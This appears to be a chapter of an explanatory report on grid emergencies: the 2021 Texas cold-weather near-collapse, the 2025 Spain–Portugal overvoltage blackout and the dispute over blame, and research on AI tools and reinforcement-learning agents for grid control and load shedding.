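The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, runs a grid that is almost separate from the rest of the continent and can import at most 1,220 MW. A severe cold spell pushed demand to a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February. At about 10 p.m., generators began failing quickly, more than half of them because equipment had frozen, and in three hours the grid lost about 6,000 MW. The table shows the next two hours, using data from FERC and NERC.

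| Time (a.m.) | Frequency (Hz) | Event | Total load shedding ordered (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | 59.958 | ERCOT declares an emergency and calls on customers who have agreed to cut their use | 0 |
| 1:07 | 59.868 | ERCOT raises the emergency level and calls on more of them | 0 |
| 1:20 | 59.944 | ERCOT orders 1,000 MW of load shedding | 1,000 |
| 1:26 | 60.001 | The frequency recovers | 1,000 |
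| 1:45 | 59.820 | ERCOT orders another 1,000 MW | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | ERCOT orders another 3,000 MW | 5,000 |
| 1:51 | below 59.4 | A nine-minute timer starts on many generators' relays | 5,000 |
| 1:54 | 59.304 | The frequency reaches its lowest point | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | 59.306 | ERCOT orders another 3,500 MW, and the frequency climbs back above 59.4 | 8,500 |
| 2:00 | rising | ERCOT orders another 2,000 MW | 10,500 |
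| 2:02 | above 60 | The frequency is back to normal | 10,500 |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of what was still running. That would probably have blacked out most or all of the Texas grid.

The orders took several minutes to work because ERCOT relies on the companies that run the lines to disconnect customers. It tells them how much to cut, and they choose the circuits. Between 1:45 and 1:54 ERCOT ordered 4,000 MW of cuts, but demand fell by only about 1,100 MW. By 2:09 demand had fallen by a further 6,800 MW as the later orders took effect. The operators had to act on where the frequency was heading, because if they had waited for the timer to start before giving their first large order, most of the effect might have come after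 the timer ran out.

FERC and NERC concluded that the operators had correctly implemented the emergency measures, and given what the operators could see, that seems right. There was a case for cutting more at 1:20, because reserves were below the level that triggers the highest stage of emergency and stayed there after the first order. But the frequency was back to normal by 1:26, and every extra megawatt cut would have left more people without heating on a freezing night. The reserve figures, the operators' main gauge of the remaining margin, were also unreliable, and ERCOT later found that some companies had been slow to update them. At 1:49 the recorded reserve was higher than it had been half an hour earlier, though the frequency had plunged in the meantime.

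The relays that shed load automatically came very close to tripping in full. At 1:54, with the frequency a few thousandths of a hertz above their threshold, some of them cut off 276 MW. Shedding the full 5% block on top of what the operators had ordered might have stopped the decline, or it might have made the frequency or voltage overshoot and knocked out more generators. FERC and NERC wrote that only a detailed simulation could show which.

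### Cutting the power that supplied the gas

By 2:30 the grid was stable and ERCOT had ordered 1,500 MW restored. But generators kept failing as the cold continued, and by that evening the load shedding had reached 20,000 MW. The load shedding itself may have contributed to the generator failures.

Gas-fired power stations need a steady supply of gas, and many of the wells and processing plants that provide it run on electricity from the grid. The companies that carried out ERCOT's orders had lists of critical customers, such as hospitals and police stations, whose circuits they tried to leave on. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on those lists or otherwise protected. When a company cut a circuit that supplied one of them, less gas reached the power stations, which could force ERCOT to order more cuts.

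Suppose that every 1,000 MW of load shedding cuts off the gas that power stations need to generate 200 MW. Making up for that takes another 200 MW of cuts, which removes a further 40 MW of generation, and so on. An initial shortage of 10,000 MW then leads to 12,500 MW of load shedding in total. The actual size of the effect in Texas is unknown, because ice and wind were cutting power to gas facilities at the same time. FERC and NERC said only that load shedding partly contributed to the decline in gas production. Load shedding also cannot explain the near-collapse before 2 a.m., which began with frozen equipment before ERCOT had ordered any cuts.

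ERCOT did not anticipate the problem because the companies, not ERCOT, choose which circuits to disconnect. Each company could see only its own area and had no particular reason to know which power station depended on which gas plant. ERCOT's information about the electricity grid was accurate and good enough to save the grid, but it did not cover the gas network on which the grid depended.

In the neighbouring region to the north, which ordered much smaller cuts, two companies avoided this problem by contacting gas operators during the emergency. They then either left the gas circuits on or made sure that the facilities had their own generators. Companies can do this when they have to cut a modest amount for a few hours. ERCOT's companies had only minutes to act, so they could have spared the gas facilities only by identifying them beforehand.

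### The cost and the remedies

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, while the temperature stayed below freezing. FERC and NERC reported in 2021 that at least 210 people had died and that most of the deaths were linked to the outages, with causes including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Some of those who died had lost power because the storm brought down local lines, so the figure does not measure the effect of ERCOT's orders alone.

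Rolling blackouts are supposed to spread the hardship by moving from one group of customers to the next, but Texas had too few circuits to rotate. ERCOT's rules reserve at least 25% of demand for the automatic relays, and on 15 and 16 February operators had to cut between 14% and 28%. If hospitals and other critical customers make up another 20%, the remaining 55% has to bear the whole cut, and at the worst point each of those customers would be without power about half the time even if the rotation worked perfectly. It did not, and companies had to use some of the circuits reserved for the relays, which meant those circuits could not have helped if the frequency had plunged again.

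NERC's revised emergency standard, EOP-011-4, deals with the gas supply. FERC approved it in February 2024, and FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* says it is essential to protect the critical gas facilities that serve power stations. Texas RE, which oversees compliance in the state, explains in *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* that companies that run transmission lines now have to consider how load shedding would affect such facilities. It adds that the standard also covers automatic load shedding and applies to local distribution companies, many of which own the circuits involved.

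A duty to "consider" gas facilities is weaker than a duty to keep them on, and the quality of the lists will depend on the information gas companies provide. Protecting more circuits also leaves fewer to share the cuts, so some households will be without power for longer. That is worthwhile if the gas keeps a large power station running, but not if a utility protects every well whose operator requests it.

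Preventing the generators from freezing would help more, because it reduces the need for load shedding. A separate cold-weather standard, EOP-012-3, took effect on 1 October 2025, according to FERC (2025). A cold spell in February 2011 had already disabled power stations and gas facilities in the region and forced operators to shed load. Companies and regulators then had ten years to prepare the grid for the cold before the 2021 emergency, when ERCOT's operators had two hours to save it.

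### Two different gaps in what operators knew

ERCOT's operators could act in time largely because they could see the danger in one number they measured directly, the grid's frequency. FirstEnergy's frequency charts kept working all afternoon, but they revealed little because the eastern grid is so large that its frequency barely moves when a few lines fail in Ohio. To recognise the emergency, someone had to know which lines had failed and work out what would happen if another did. Both steps depended on software that was not working properly at either FirstEnergy or MISO.

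Giving FirstEnergy's operators more authority would therefore have changed nothing, because they did not know they needed to use it. Automatic relays around Cleveland might have done more, since they could have cut off customers when the voltage fell too low, without the alarm software or anyone's permission. NERC listed the lack of such relays as a matter for further study. It had reason to be careful, because other relays helped spread the blackout by disconnecting heavily loaded lines as if they had short-circuited. How well a relay with final authority over a circuit works depends on its settings, much as the Patriot computer's performance depended on its broad criteria for identifying a missile.

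ERCOT had enough authority, and a faster or better-informed operator in its control room would not have kept the gas plants from losing power. The division of labour was sensible, because ERCOT could judge how much power to cut and the local companies knew their own networks. But they lacked a list of the circuits that supplied gas plants, which someone should have drawn up before the storm. Making that list would be much easier than setting up a new chain of command, though it depends on someone thinking to ask what else the circuits supply.

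MISO and PJM also faced an emergency that week and handled it far better than they had in 2003. Early on 15 February, MISO could have relieved its overloaded lines by cutting its western neighbour's imports, but that neighbour was also short of power. Instead, MISO worked with PJM, which shut down some wind farms to ease the load, and this delayed the cuts by about three hours. The next evening MISO's southern region ran short. At 5:50 p.m. MISO asked its neighbours to let more power through, but 20 minutes later they replied that their lines could not take the extra load. At 6:40 it ordered 700 MW of load shedding on its own authority, and about two hours later it ordered the last of the affected customers reconnected.

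## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

At about 12:32 on 28 April 2025, voltage in Spain began to climb, and 90 seconds later mainland Spain and Portugal had lost all power. Load-shedding orders like those that saved the Texas grid, which took several minutes to work, would have been too slow. The blackout cut off more than 50 million people, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain.

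ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, was the controller, but in the last half minute the outcome depended on relays at individual power plants.

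### Why high voltage spreads

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, and Spain's largest lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage differs from place to place, so operators must control it locally. They do this mainly through reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment in each cycle of the alternating current without doing useful work. By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and raise the voltage, while coils, such as those in electric motors, absorb it and lower the voltage (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

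A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces is nearly constant, but the amount it absorbs rises with the square of the current, so a line carrying half the current absorbs only a quarter as much. A heavily loaded line therefore lowers the voltage, and a lightly loaded one raises it.

Large conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously and automatically. Operators also have shunt reactors, big coils that absorb reactive power, but in Spain they had to switch these on and off by hand. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a "fixed power factor", absorbing reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical setting, a plant that cuts its output by 500 megawatts (MW) also stops absorbing about 100 megavolt-amperes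 of reactive power (MVAr).

Excessive voltage can damage equipment, so relays disconnect a plant when the voltage passes a set level. If the plant was absorbing reactive power, losing it raises the voltage at neighbouring plants, whose relays may then disconnect them too. Suppose five plants have relays set at 436, 437, 438, 439 and 440 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kV. If the grid is at 435 kV and the voltage rises by 1 kV, the first plant disconnects. This raises the voltage to 437.5 kV, which disconnects the second plant, and the other three soon follow. At 420 kV, the same 1 kV rise would not disconnect any plants. But if the owners had set all five relays 15 kV lower, 420 kV would be as dangerous as 435 kV is with the original settings. The grid's safety depends on the gap between its operating voltage and the voltage at which plants disconnect, and people choose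 both in advance.

### A morning of switching by hand

On that sunny spring day, wind and solar plants generated about 70% of Spain's electricity, much of it in the south-west. According to Bialek, only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, few of them in the south. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes this as the lowest number scheduled on any day in 2025. One unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, then ran security checks in the morning and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

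The voltage began to swing noticeably at 10:30. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, mostly of reactors and lines. It points out that control-room software typically reassesses a grid every five or ten minutes, so operators who switch equipment quickly can make further changes before the software shows them the effects of earlier ones.

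Two oscillations followed, in which power surged back and forth across the grid. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and came from the electronic converters of a plant in southern Spain, which Red Eléctrica (2026) places in Badajoz province. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe, a known pattern. Oscillations can grow until the grid breaks up, so the Spanish and French operators took the steps in their common protocol, several of which also raised the voltage.

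| Step | Why it helps against oscillations | Why it raises the voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect ten 400 kV lines | Ties the regions together more firmly | Each line carries less current and absorbs less reactive power |
| Reduce exports to France | Eases the flow between regions | Lines across Spain carry less current |
| Switch off some shunt reactors | Supports the voltage when it dips | The reactors no longer absorb reactive power |

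At 12:32 the oscillations had died down and the grid looked healthy, though EPRI doubts that the operators had dealt with the cause, since several oscillations had occurred that morning. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the voltage had settled below 420 kV, and Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV. About 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in service. The rest was available, but someone had to decide to use it and then switch it on.

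### Ninety seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | The voltage starts to rise, and over the next 48 seconds large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
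| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The first loss of output came from plants generating less, not from an emergency, and the rules set no limit on how fast they could reduce generation. Enlit World reports the panel's warning that solar plants can cut their output abruptly when electricity prices turn negative. When a fixed-power-factor plant does this for commercial reasons, it also causes a sudden change in voltage control.

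The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr. Including the 100 MVAr lost when the large plants reduced their output, the grid had lost about 265 MVAr of absorption before anything happened in Badajoz. The operators then had 19 seconds to notice the loss, realise that the voltage was the danger, choose reactors in the right places and switch them on. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, as Albustami and Taha note, and that only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage rise.

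The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying grid incidents only counts voltage violations that last more than 30 seconds, so it did not count the overvoltage that blacked out two countries (gruizlegal, *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*, 2026, a blog reprint of a chapter of the panel's report). The 30-second threshold may suit operators who correct voltage by hand, but it is far too long for a cascade of relays.

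### What the control room could not see

Red Eléctrica could not observe most generators smaller than 1 MW, such as the solar panels on house roofs. According to Digital Substation, the local distribution companies could not see them in real time either. When a rooftop system disconnects, the house draws its electricity from the grid instead, so lost generation looks like higher demand. In the minute before the Granada disconnection, net demand on the local networks rose by about 317 MW, and the panel attributed part of that to rooftop solar. A further 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected, for reasons the panel could not establish.

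Much of this is still unclear because nobody recorded it. According to pv magazine, plant owners told the panel they had no fault records for disconnections before the blackout, and the information on rooftop systems came from two inverter manufacturers who volunteered it. Their data show that the systems tended to disconnect as the transmission voltage rose, but the two companies' customers may not be representative of the whole country.

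The operators also could not see the voltages inside the larger plants. The Granada transformer disconnected when its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, below the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe. Its relay was responding to a different voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants connect through shared substations, and EPRI explains that fast changes on the 400 kV side produced excessive voltage on the 220 kV side, where protection disconnected the plants. The control room's reading was accurate but did not show how close the relay was to its limit.

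Some plants also disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Plants had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel found some relays set below the required level and others that acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation reports at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements, while Red Eléctrica counts at least nine. Whether plants at Badajoz disconnected too early is harder to judge from the published readings. The last readings there were between about 430 and 434 kV, but the voltage was rising so fast that a reading even a few seconds old could have been well below the actual voltage.

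### Why load shedding did not help

As generators disconnected, the frequency fell, and relays automatically cut off pumps and then blocks of customers. The panel found that these defences had worked correctly, but they could not stop the collapse and may have hastened it. Customers' motors absorb reactive power, and their demand keeps current flowing through the lines. Bialek explains that cutting off customers therefore raised the voltage again, and more generators disconnected.

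Engineers had built these defences for a shortage of generation. A relay that measures only frequency responds the same way whether a power station has frozen or a plant has disconnected because of high voltage. Shedding load helps in the first case but can do harm in the second. It can also disconnect rooftop solar on the same circuits, which removes generation when the grid is short of it.

The panel found in simulations that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe even with more inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide. A lack of inertia in Spain was a popular explanation for the blackout at the time. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Automatic switches on the idle reactors would have been a more suitable defence because they would have responded to the voltage itself.

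### Authority written into relay settings

In those last seconds, each relay in effect had final authority over its own plant. The people who chose the relays' thresholds and delays, perhaps years earlier, had made the real decision. They had delegated authority in advance, as a commander does by giving a battery standing orders, though many of them probably did not think of it that way. The panel found that some conventional power stations, whose job was to steady the voltage, seemed to be running on the manufacturer's default settings.

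A plant's owner pays for damaged equipment but bears only a tiny share of the cost of a national blackout, so a cautious owner will tend to set the relay too low. Each relay also protects only its own plant, whereas two TCAS computers coordinate their orders. Someone responsible for the whole grid therefore needs to check the settings. They should not simply be set as high as possible, because a destroyed transformer may take much longer to replace than a blackout takes to end.

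Spain's operating limit was also part of the problem. A rule dating from 1998 allowed 435 kV, the voltage at which some plants were entitled to disconnect, so an operator could have obeyed the rule and had no margin. Portugal kept its grid below 420 kV and required its renewable plants to help control the voltage automatically. No Portuguese generator disconnected before 12:33:18, by which time Spain had lost 2,500 MW. The comparison is imperfect because the voltage rise began in Spain, but it supports the view that different rules could have contained the rise.

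Better software could also have given the operators more time. Albustami and Taha developed a program that estimates the voltage at every relay after each event that might come next, and shows which plants would disconnect. They tested it on a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. It flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the few seconds in which relays act. An operator could have used such a warning at 12:25 to switch reactors back on, but at 12:33 it would have been useless. The program needs the relay settings, which the control room often did not have. It marks plants with missing data as unknown, and Red Eléctrica could have used even a list of those to decide which plants to ask for data.

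### The dispute over blame

The Spanish government's inquiry, in its *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025), faulted both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and some power plants. It found that the grid had too little voltage control that day, partly because Red Eléctrica had scheduled few plants able to provide it and partly because some of those plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

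Red Eléctrica denies that it was at fault. Its press release on the panel's findings was headlined "Red Eléctrica no falló" ("Red Eléctrica did not fail"). The company points out that the panel did not list its scheduling among the causes, and that simulations by panel members from outside the company showed no blackout if the conventional plants had absorbed more reactive power. It also argues that operators have to keep a grid safe against any single failure, but that this blackout involved at least nine incorrect disconnections.

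The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the nine disconnections had a common cause in the rising voltage, much as untrimmed trees accounted for all three of FirstEnergy's lost lines. But Spain's grid operator was entitled to assume that plants would stay connected up to the legal limit, and it could not have inspected their relays from its control room.

The generating companies blame the way Red Eléctrica ran the grid. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, which does not assign blame but mostly covers problems on the operator's side: the missing unit, the heavy manual switching, and voltages that rose into the emergency range during the morning. Red Eléctrica insists that the voltage stayed within limits. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a voltage between 420 and 435 kV was abnormal by European standards but permitted in Spain. EPRI's data came partly from the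 companies that funded the review, so its selection of problems deserves some caution, but the panel also criticised the manual reactors and the wide voltage range.

The rule for conventional plants was also poor. They had to meet their reactive-power target at least 75% of the time, and several did not. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, Miguel de Simón Martín, an engineer at the University of León, said that compliance was measured in hourly samples, that missing the target carried no penalty, and that the reason for the shortfall remains unclear. A plant that met its target for 18 hours a day could pass even if it contributed nothing in the other six. The rule also did not specify how fast a plant had to respond, and it could not guarantee help in the particular minutes when operators needed it.

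The renewable plants had mostly followed the rules. The solar industry says in Strategic Energy (2025) that regulations barred the plants from controlling voltage, although they were technically able to. EPRI (2025) had also noted that Spain had required this capability for many years without using it. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that "the problem is not renewable energy, but voltage control".

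The panel established how the blackout happened but explicitly left the question of legal fault to national authorities. Spain's politicians disagree about who was responsible. Libertad Digital's *Lluvia de expedientes de la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) reports that, after a Senate inquiry, the opposition People's Party held the energy minister and the head of Red Eléctrica's parent company directly responsible, while the governing Socialists blamed a combination of factors.

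In April 2026 the CNMC, Spain's competition and energy regulator, opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a suspected "very serious" infringement connected with its scheduling of power plants on the day of the blackout, and 19 "serious" cases against generating plants, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica* (2026). The regulator stressed that the cases do not by themselves attribute the blackout to those companies. It later opened more cases and expects to close about fifty in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). By early December 2026 it had calculated the first proposed fines, which are for minor infringements and cannot exceed €600,000 each, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas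 las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports three very serious cases, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company.

### New rules for the next voltage rise

The panel's main recommendations would move decisions out of the last minute:

- Wind and solar plants should respond to the voltage automatically wherever possible.
- Reactors should switch on without waiting for an operator.
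- Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, like the rest of Europe.
- Grid operators should verify relay settings, and investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days.
- Small solar systems should be able to ride through a brief spike.
- Automatic defences should detect fast voltage changes, and load shedding should take account of the solar panels on each circuit.

According to Bialek, changes since the blackout include further rules on grid stability, and Red Eléctrica has begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage. In a statement, the company says many of the recommendations are already in place or under way, but it does not specify which. In October 2026 the CNMC admonished Red Eléctrica over coordination failures and opened a review of its protocols, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC apercibe a Red Eléctrica por fallos de coordinación* (2026).

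A lower voltage limit will cost money, because Red Eléctrica will need more equipment or more running power stations to absorb reactive power on sunny days. Checking relay settings is much cheaper and should come first. If a plant disconnects too early on a quiet afternoon, it does little harm, and investigating the disconnection will reveal the wrong setting.

The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to monitor them. The panel found that the blackout's causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe, whose investigators had already recommended better voltage support. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported, another ENTSO-E panel concluded that excessive voltage had caused a blackout in North Macedonia too.

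## AI in grid control rooms

During the Iberian cascade, Red Eléctrica's operators had 19 seconds to respond by hand. Software can choose a response in a fraction of a second, but most of the AI that grid operators have described publicly only reads data or makes suggestions, and a person decides what to do. Researchers have trained AI to cut off customers by itself, mainly on simulated grids.

### Reading, recommending and commanding

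Grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and predict swings in supply and demand, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory. Some newer tools use language models. EPRI has built one called aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about a grid's alarms and operating data, such as which alarms keep switching on and off. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) offers it as a free demonstration. EPRI claims that its safeguards "eliminate hallucinations", meaning invented answers, but gives no error rates. FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped working in 2003, so such a tool would have helped the company only if it had also read the line measurements.

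This year EPRI added basic suggested actions to aLLarMa, which previously only read data. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision-support software that could give Texas operators recommendations at critical moments. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports three deployments moving from pilot to production, but OATI sells this kind of software, so its account is more reliable on whether the pilots exist than on how well they work. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding more tools to support operators in real time. After its own trials, PJM (2024) cautioned that the potential of AI "will not be fully realized overnight".

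When a system only recommends an action, the operator formally makes the final decision. But an operator with a minute to act and no other source of information will probably accept the recommendation, much as the Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted their computer's classification.

Relays and fixed-rule programs have sent automatic commands on grids for decades. AI that sends commands has started to appear further from the control room. RAND, an American research organisation, describes software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and software that moves jobs such as running a washing machine to cheaper hours. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, the building software more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. A mistake by such software might leave an office cold, which is less serious than the city-wide blackout that a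 control-room mistake could cause.

AI can also affect final authority without sending live commands. EPRI's planning assistant, Raphson, runs simulations once an engineer has approved its plan. In current trials, EPRI is using it to find protective relays that would operate wrongly, and its protection agent is also meant to update their settings. Such checks might have caught the Spanish plants that disconnected too early. But relay settings determine which plants stay connected in the last seconds of an emergency, so engineers should review changes to them as carefully as they would software that opens a switch.

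### How an AI learns to shed load

Much of the research on automatic load shedding uses reinforcement learning, in which software called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent receives measurements, takes an action and gets a score called a reward. Over many attempts, the training program adjusts the agent to earn more reward.

Most of these studies deal with low voltage, roughly the opposite of the Iberian emergency. A short circuit pulls the voltage down, and motors such as those in air conditioners stall and draw so much reactive power that the voltage stays low after the fault has cleared. Cutting off some customers lets it recover, and relays currently do this by disconnecting a set amount of load if the local voltage stays too low for a set time. *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019) describes such controls as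 "set-and-forget" because engineers calculate the settings in advance from a few typical situations.

Many of the same researchers, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), Google DeepMind and elsewhere, later trained an agent on a synthetic version of the Texas grid with more than 3,000 nodes. The table describes the set-up in *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

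| Element | Texas experiment |
|---|---|
| Observations | Voltages at 468 points on the grid, and the share of load still connected at 258 places |
| Actions | Every 0.1 seconds, cut between 0 and 20% of the original load at each of those 258 places |
| Reward | Deductions for the load cut and for voltages that miss the recovery standard |

The agent learns to maximise the total reward over the whole emergency:

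total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Since every cut lowers the reward, the agent scores best by cutting as little load as it can while still restoring the voltage. Engineers choose the size of the deductions, and so decide how many customers can be disconnected for a faster recovery. The agent will learn to leave the voltage low if the penalty for low voltage is too small, and will disconnect customers unnecessarily if it is too large.

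The agent trained on a simulator because it could not practise blackouts on a live grid. The team combined 140 fault locations with 100 operating conditions to make 14,000 scenarios. In each round, the training program tested slightly altered versions of the agent on 1,200 scenarios and shifted the agent towards the versions that scored best. The researchers first trained separate agents for the main load centres, with extra practice on the cases they handled badly, and then trained the agents together to coordinate cuts across cities. A filter based on the voltage standard blocked clearly unnecessary actions. Scores levelled off after about 200 rounds, and training took 110 hours on 840 processor cores.

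The researchers then tested the agent on 56,000 scenarios with new fault locations and operating conditions. In the table, success means correctly doing nothing or, where load shedding was necessary, earning a higher reward than the fixed relays.

| Test scenarios | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No load shedding needed | 18,962 | 18,914 | 99.7% |
| Load shedding needed | 37,038 | about 34,870 | 94.1% |
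| All | 56,000 | about 53,780 | 96.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the agent beat the relays in 99.7% of test scenarios, but in the detailed results that figure is for the training scenarios, and the test figures are lower. The agent still cut 26% less load than the relays on average. After one simulated fault near Dallas, it restored the voltage by cutting about 1,300 megawatts (MW), while the relays cut more than 1,750 MW and still failed to meet the voltage standard. The agent did better because of when and where it cut load. The researchers compared it only with fixed relays, because other advanced methods needed too much computing time on a grid of that size. A better set of fixed rules might narrow the gap.

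Smaller studies have had similar results. In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) built the voltage standard into both the agent's observations and its reward, and their agent also outperformed a conventional relay. PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) describes the larger project that includes the Texas work. Using models and data from PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, PNNL reported a response about 20% faster than current industrial software and a 70% improvement in the amount of generation disconnected. This test was more realistic than one on a synthetic grid, but it was not run on a live grid.

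### When the real grid differs from the simulator

The Texas researchers changed the faults and operating conditions between training and testing, but kept the same dynamic model, which describes how generators and motors react. If that model misrepresents the motors, the agent will learn the wrong response and still pass the test, because the test contains the same error.

An agent can correct some of these errors as it goes. Suppose the voltage has to rise by 10 percentage points, and in the simulator each 100 MW of load shedding raises it by one point. The agent would cut 1,000 MW. If the real effect is only 0.7 points per 100 MW, the voltage rises by 7 points. But the agent receives new measurements a tenth of a second later and can cut another 430 MW.

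This kind of correction fails when an action has the opposite effect from the one the agent learned. In Spain, cutting off customers pushed up a voltage that was already too high. An agent trained only on low-voltage emergencies would not have been trained for that, so its behaviour would be hard to predict.

In their 2019 paper, Huang and colleagues tested agents on two small grids with altered model parameters and noisy measurements, and reported that the agents remained robust. This is reassuring about numbers that engineers know to be uncertain, but less so about assumptions that nobody has questioned. For example, engineers who simulated the Spanish grid from its official rules would have assumed that every plant stayed connected up to the legal limit, but some relays were set to disconnect plants below it.

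Faster training can add another source of error. In *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hossain, Yin and colleagues (2022) cut training time by 87.7% by replacing the slow simulator with a neural network that imitates it. But they warn that performance "falls drastically" under conditions missing from the network's training data, and that no data set can cover every condition on a large grid. Small errors also build up because each prediction feeds into the next. The researchers therefore kept retraining the network on new simulator results, which keeps it close to the simulator but cannot correct the simulator's own errors.

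Evidence from real equipment is scarcer. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a real industrial heating network. The agent kept the network stable but performed significantly worse than in simulation. Heat networks change slowly, so a person usually has time to notice and correct a poor decision, but a voltage emergency may be over in seconds.

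### RAND's simulations of a grid with many AI operators

AI systems that would each be harmless alone can also cause trouble together. The RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025) models a grid as a game between two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce and bear the cost. Load aggregators, which manage consumption for groups of customers, choose how much power to take and gain from using it. The grid's overall score is the total benefit minus the total cost and a heavy penalty for a mismatch between supply and demand.

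On each turn, the model disconnects some operators from the communication network at random and picks one operator to reconsider its choice. If that operator is still connected, it selects an option with this probability:

P(option) = exp(T × payoff of the option) ÷ sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available options

The operator picks the best option more reliably when T is higher, but it still sometimes picks a poor one. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each kind, and in separate cases to six operators of only one kind. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each case.

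They modelled four possible advantages of AI separately. It might let operators decide more often, lose contact less often, pick the best option more reliably, or consider every possible option instead of only those close to their current choice. Only the wider choice of options caused performance to decline as more operators gained AI. The best possible score was close to zero.

| Operators able to consider every option | Final scores |
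|---|---|
| A few | About −15,000 on average |
| Many | A growing share of runs drifted towards −4,500,000 |
| None | About −970,000 |

Tapia and colleagues attribute the decline to the size of the occasional mistake. An operator limited to nearby options can make only small mistakes, which the next operator can usually offset. When every option is available, an operator will occasionally choose one that is far in the wrong direction. The next operator may be of the wrong kind to compensate, have too little room to do so, or make its own mistake. More AI operators also mean more chances of a large mistake. If one AI decision in 1,000 is badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad decision is about 10% in 100 decisions and 55% in 800.

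RAND's article for general readers gives a different explanation, that operators without AI struggled to respond to unexpected moves by operators who had it. If so, giving everyone AI might solve the problem. In the working paper, however, the operators without AI steadied the grid, and replacing them would make the grid less stable.

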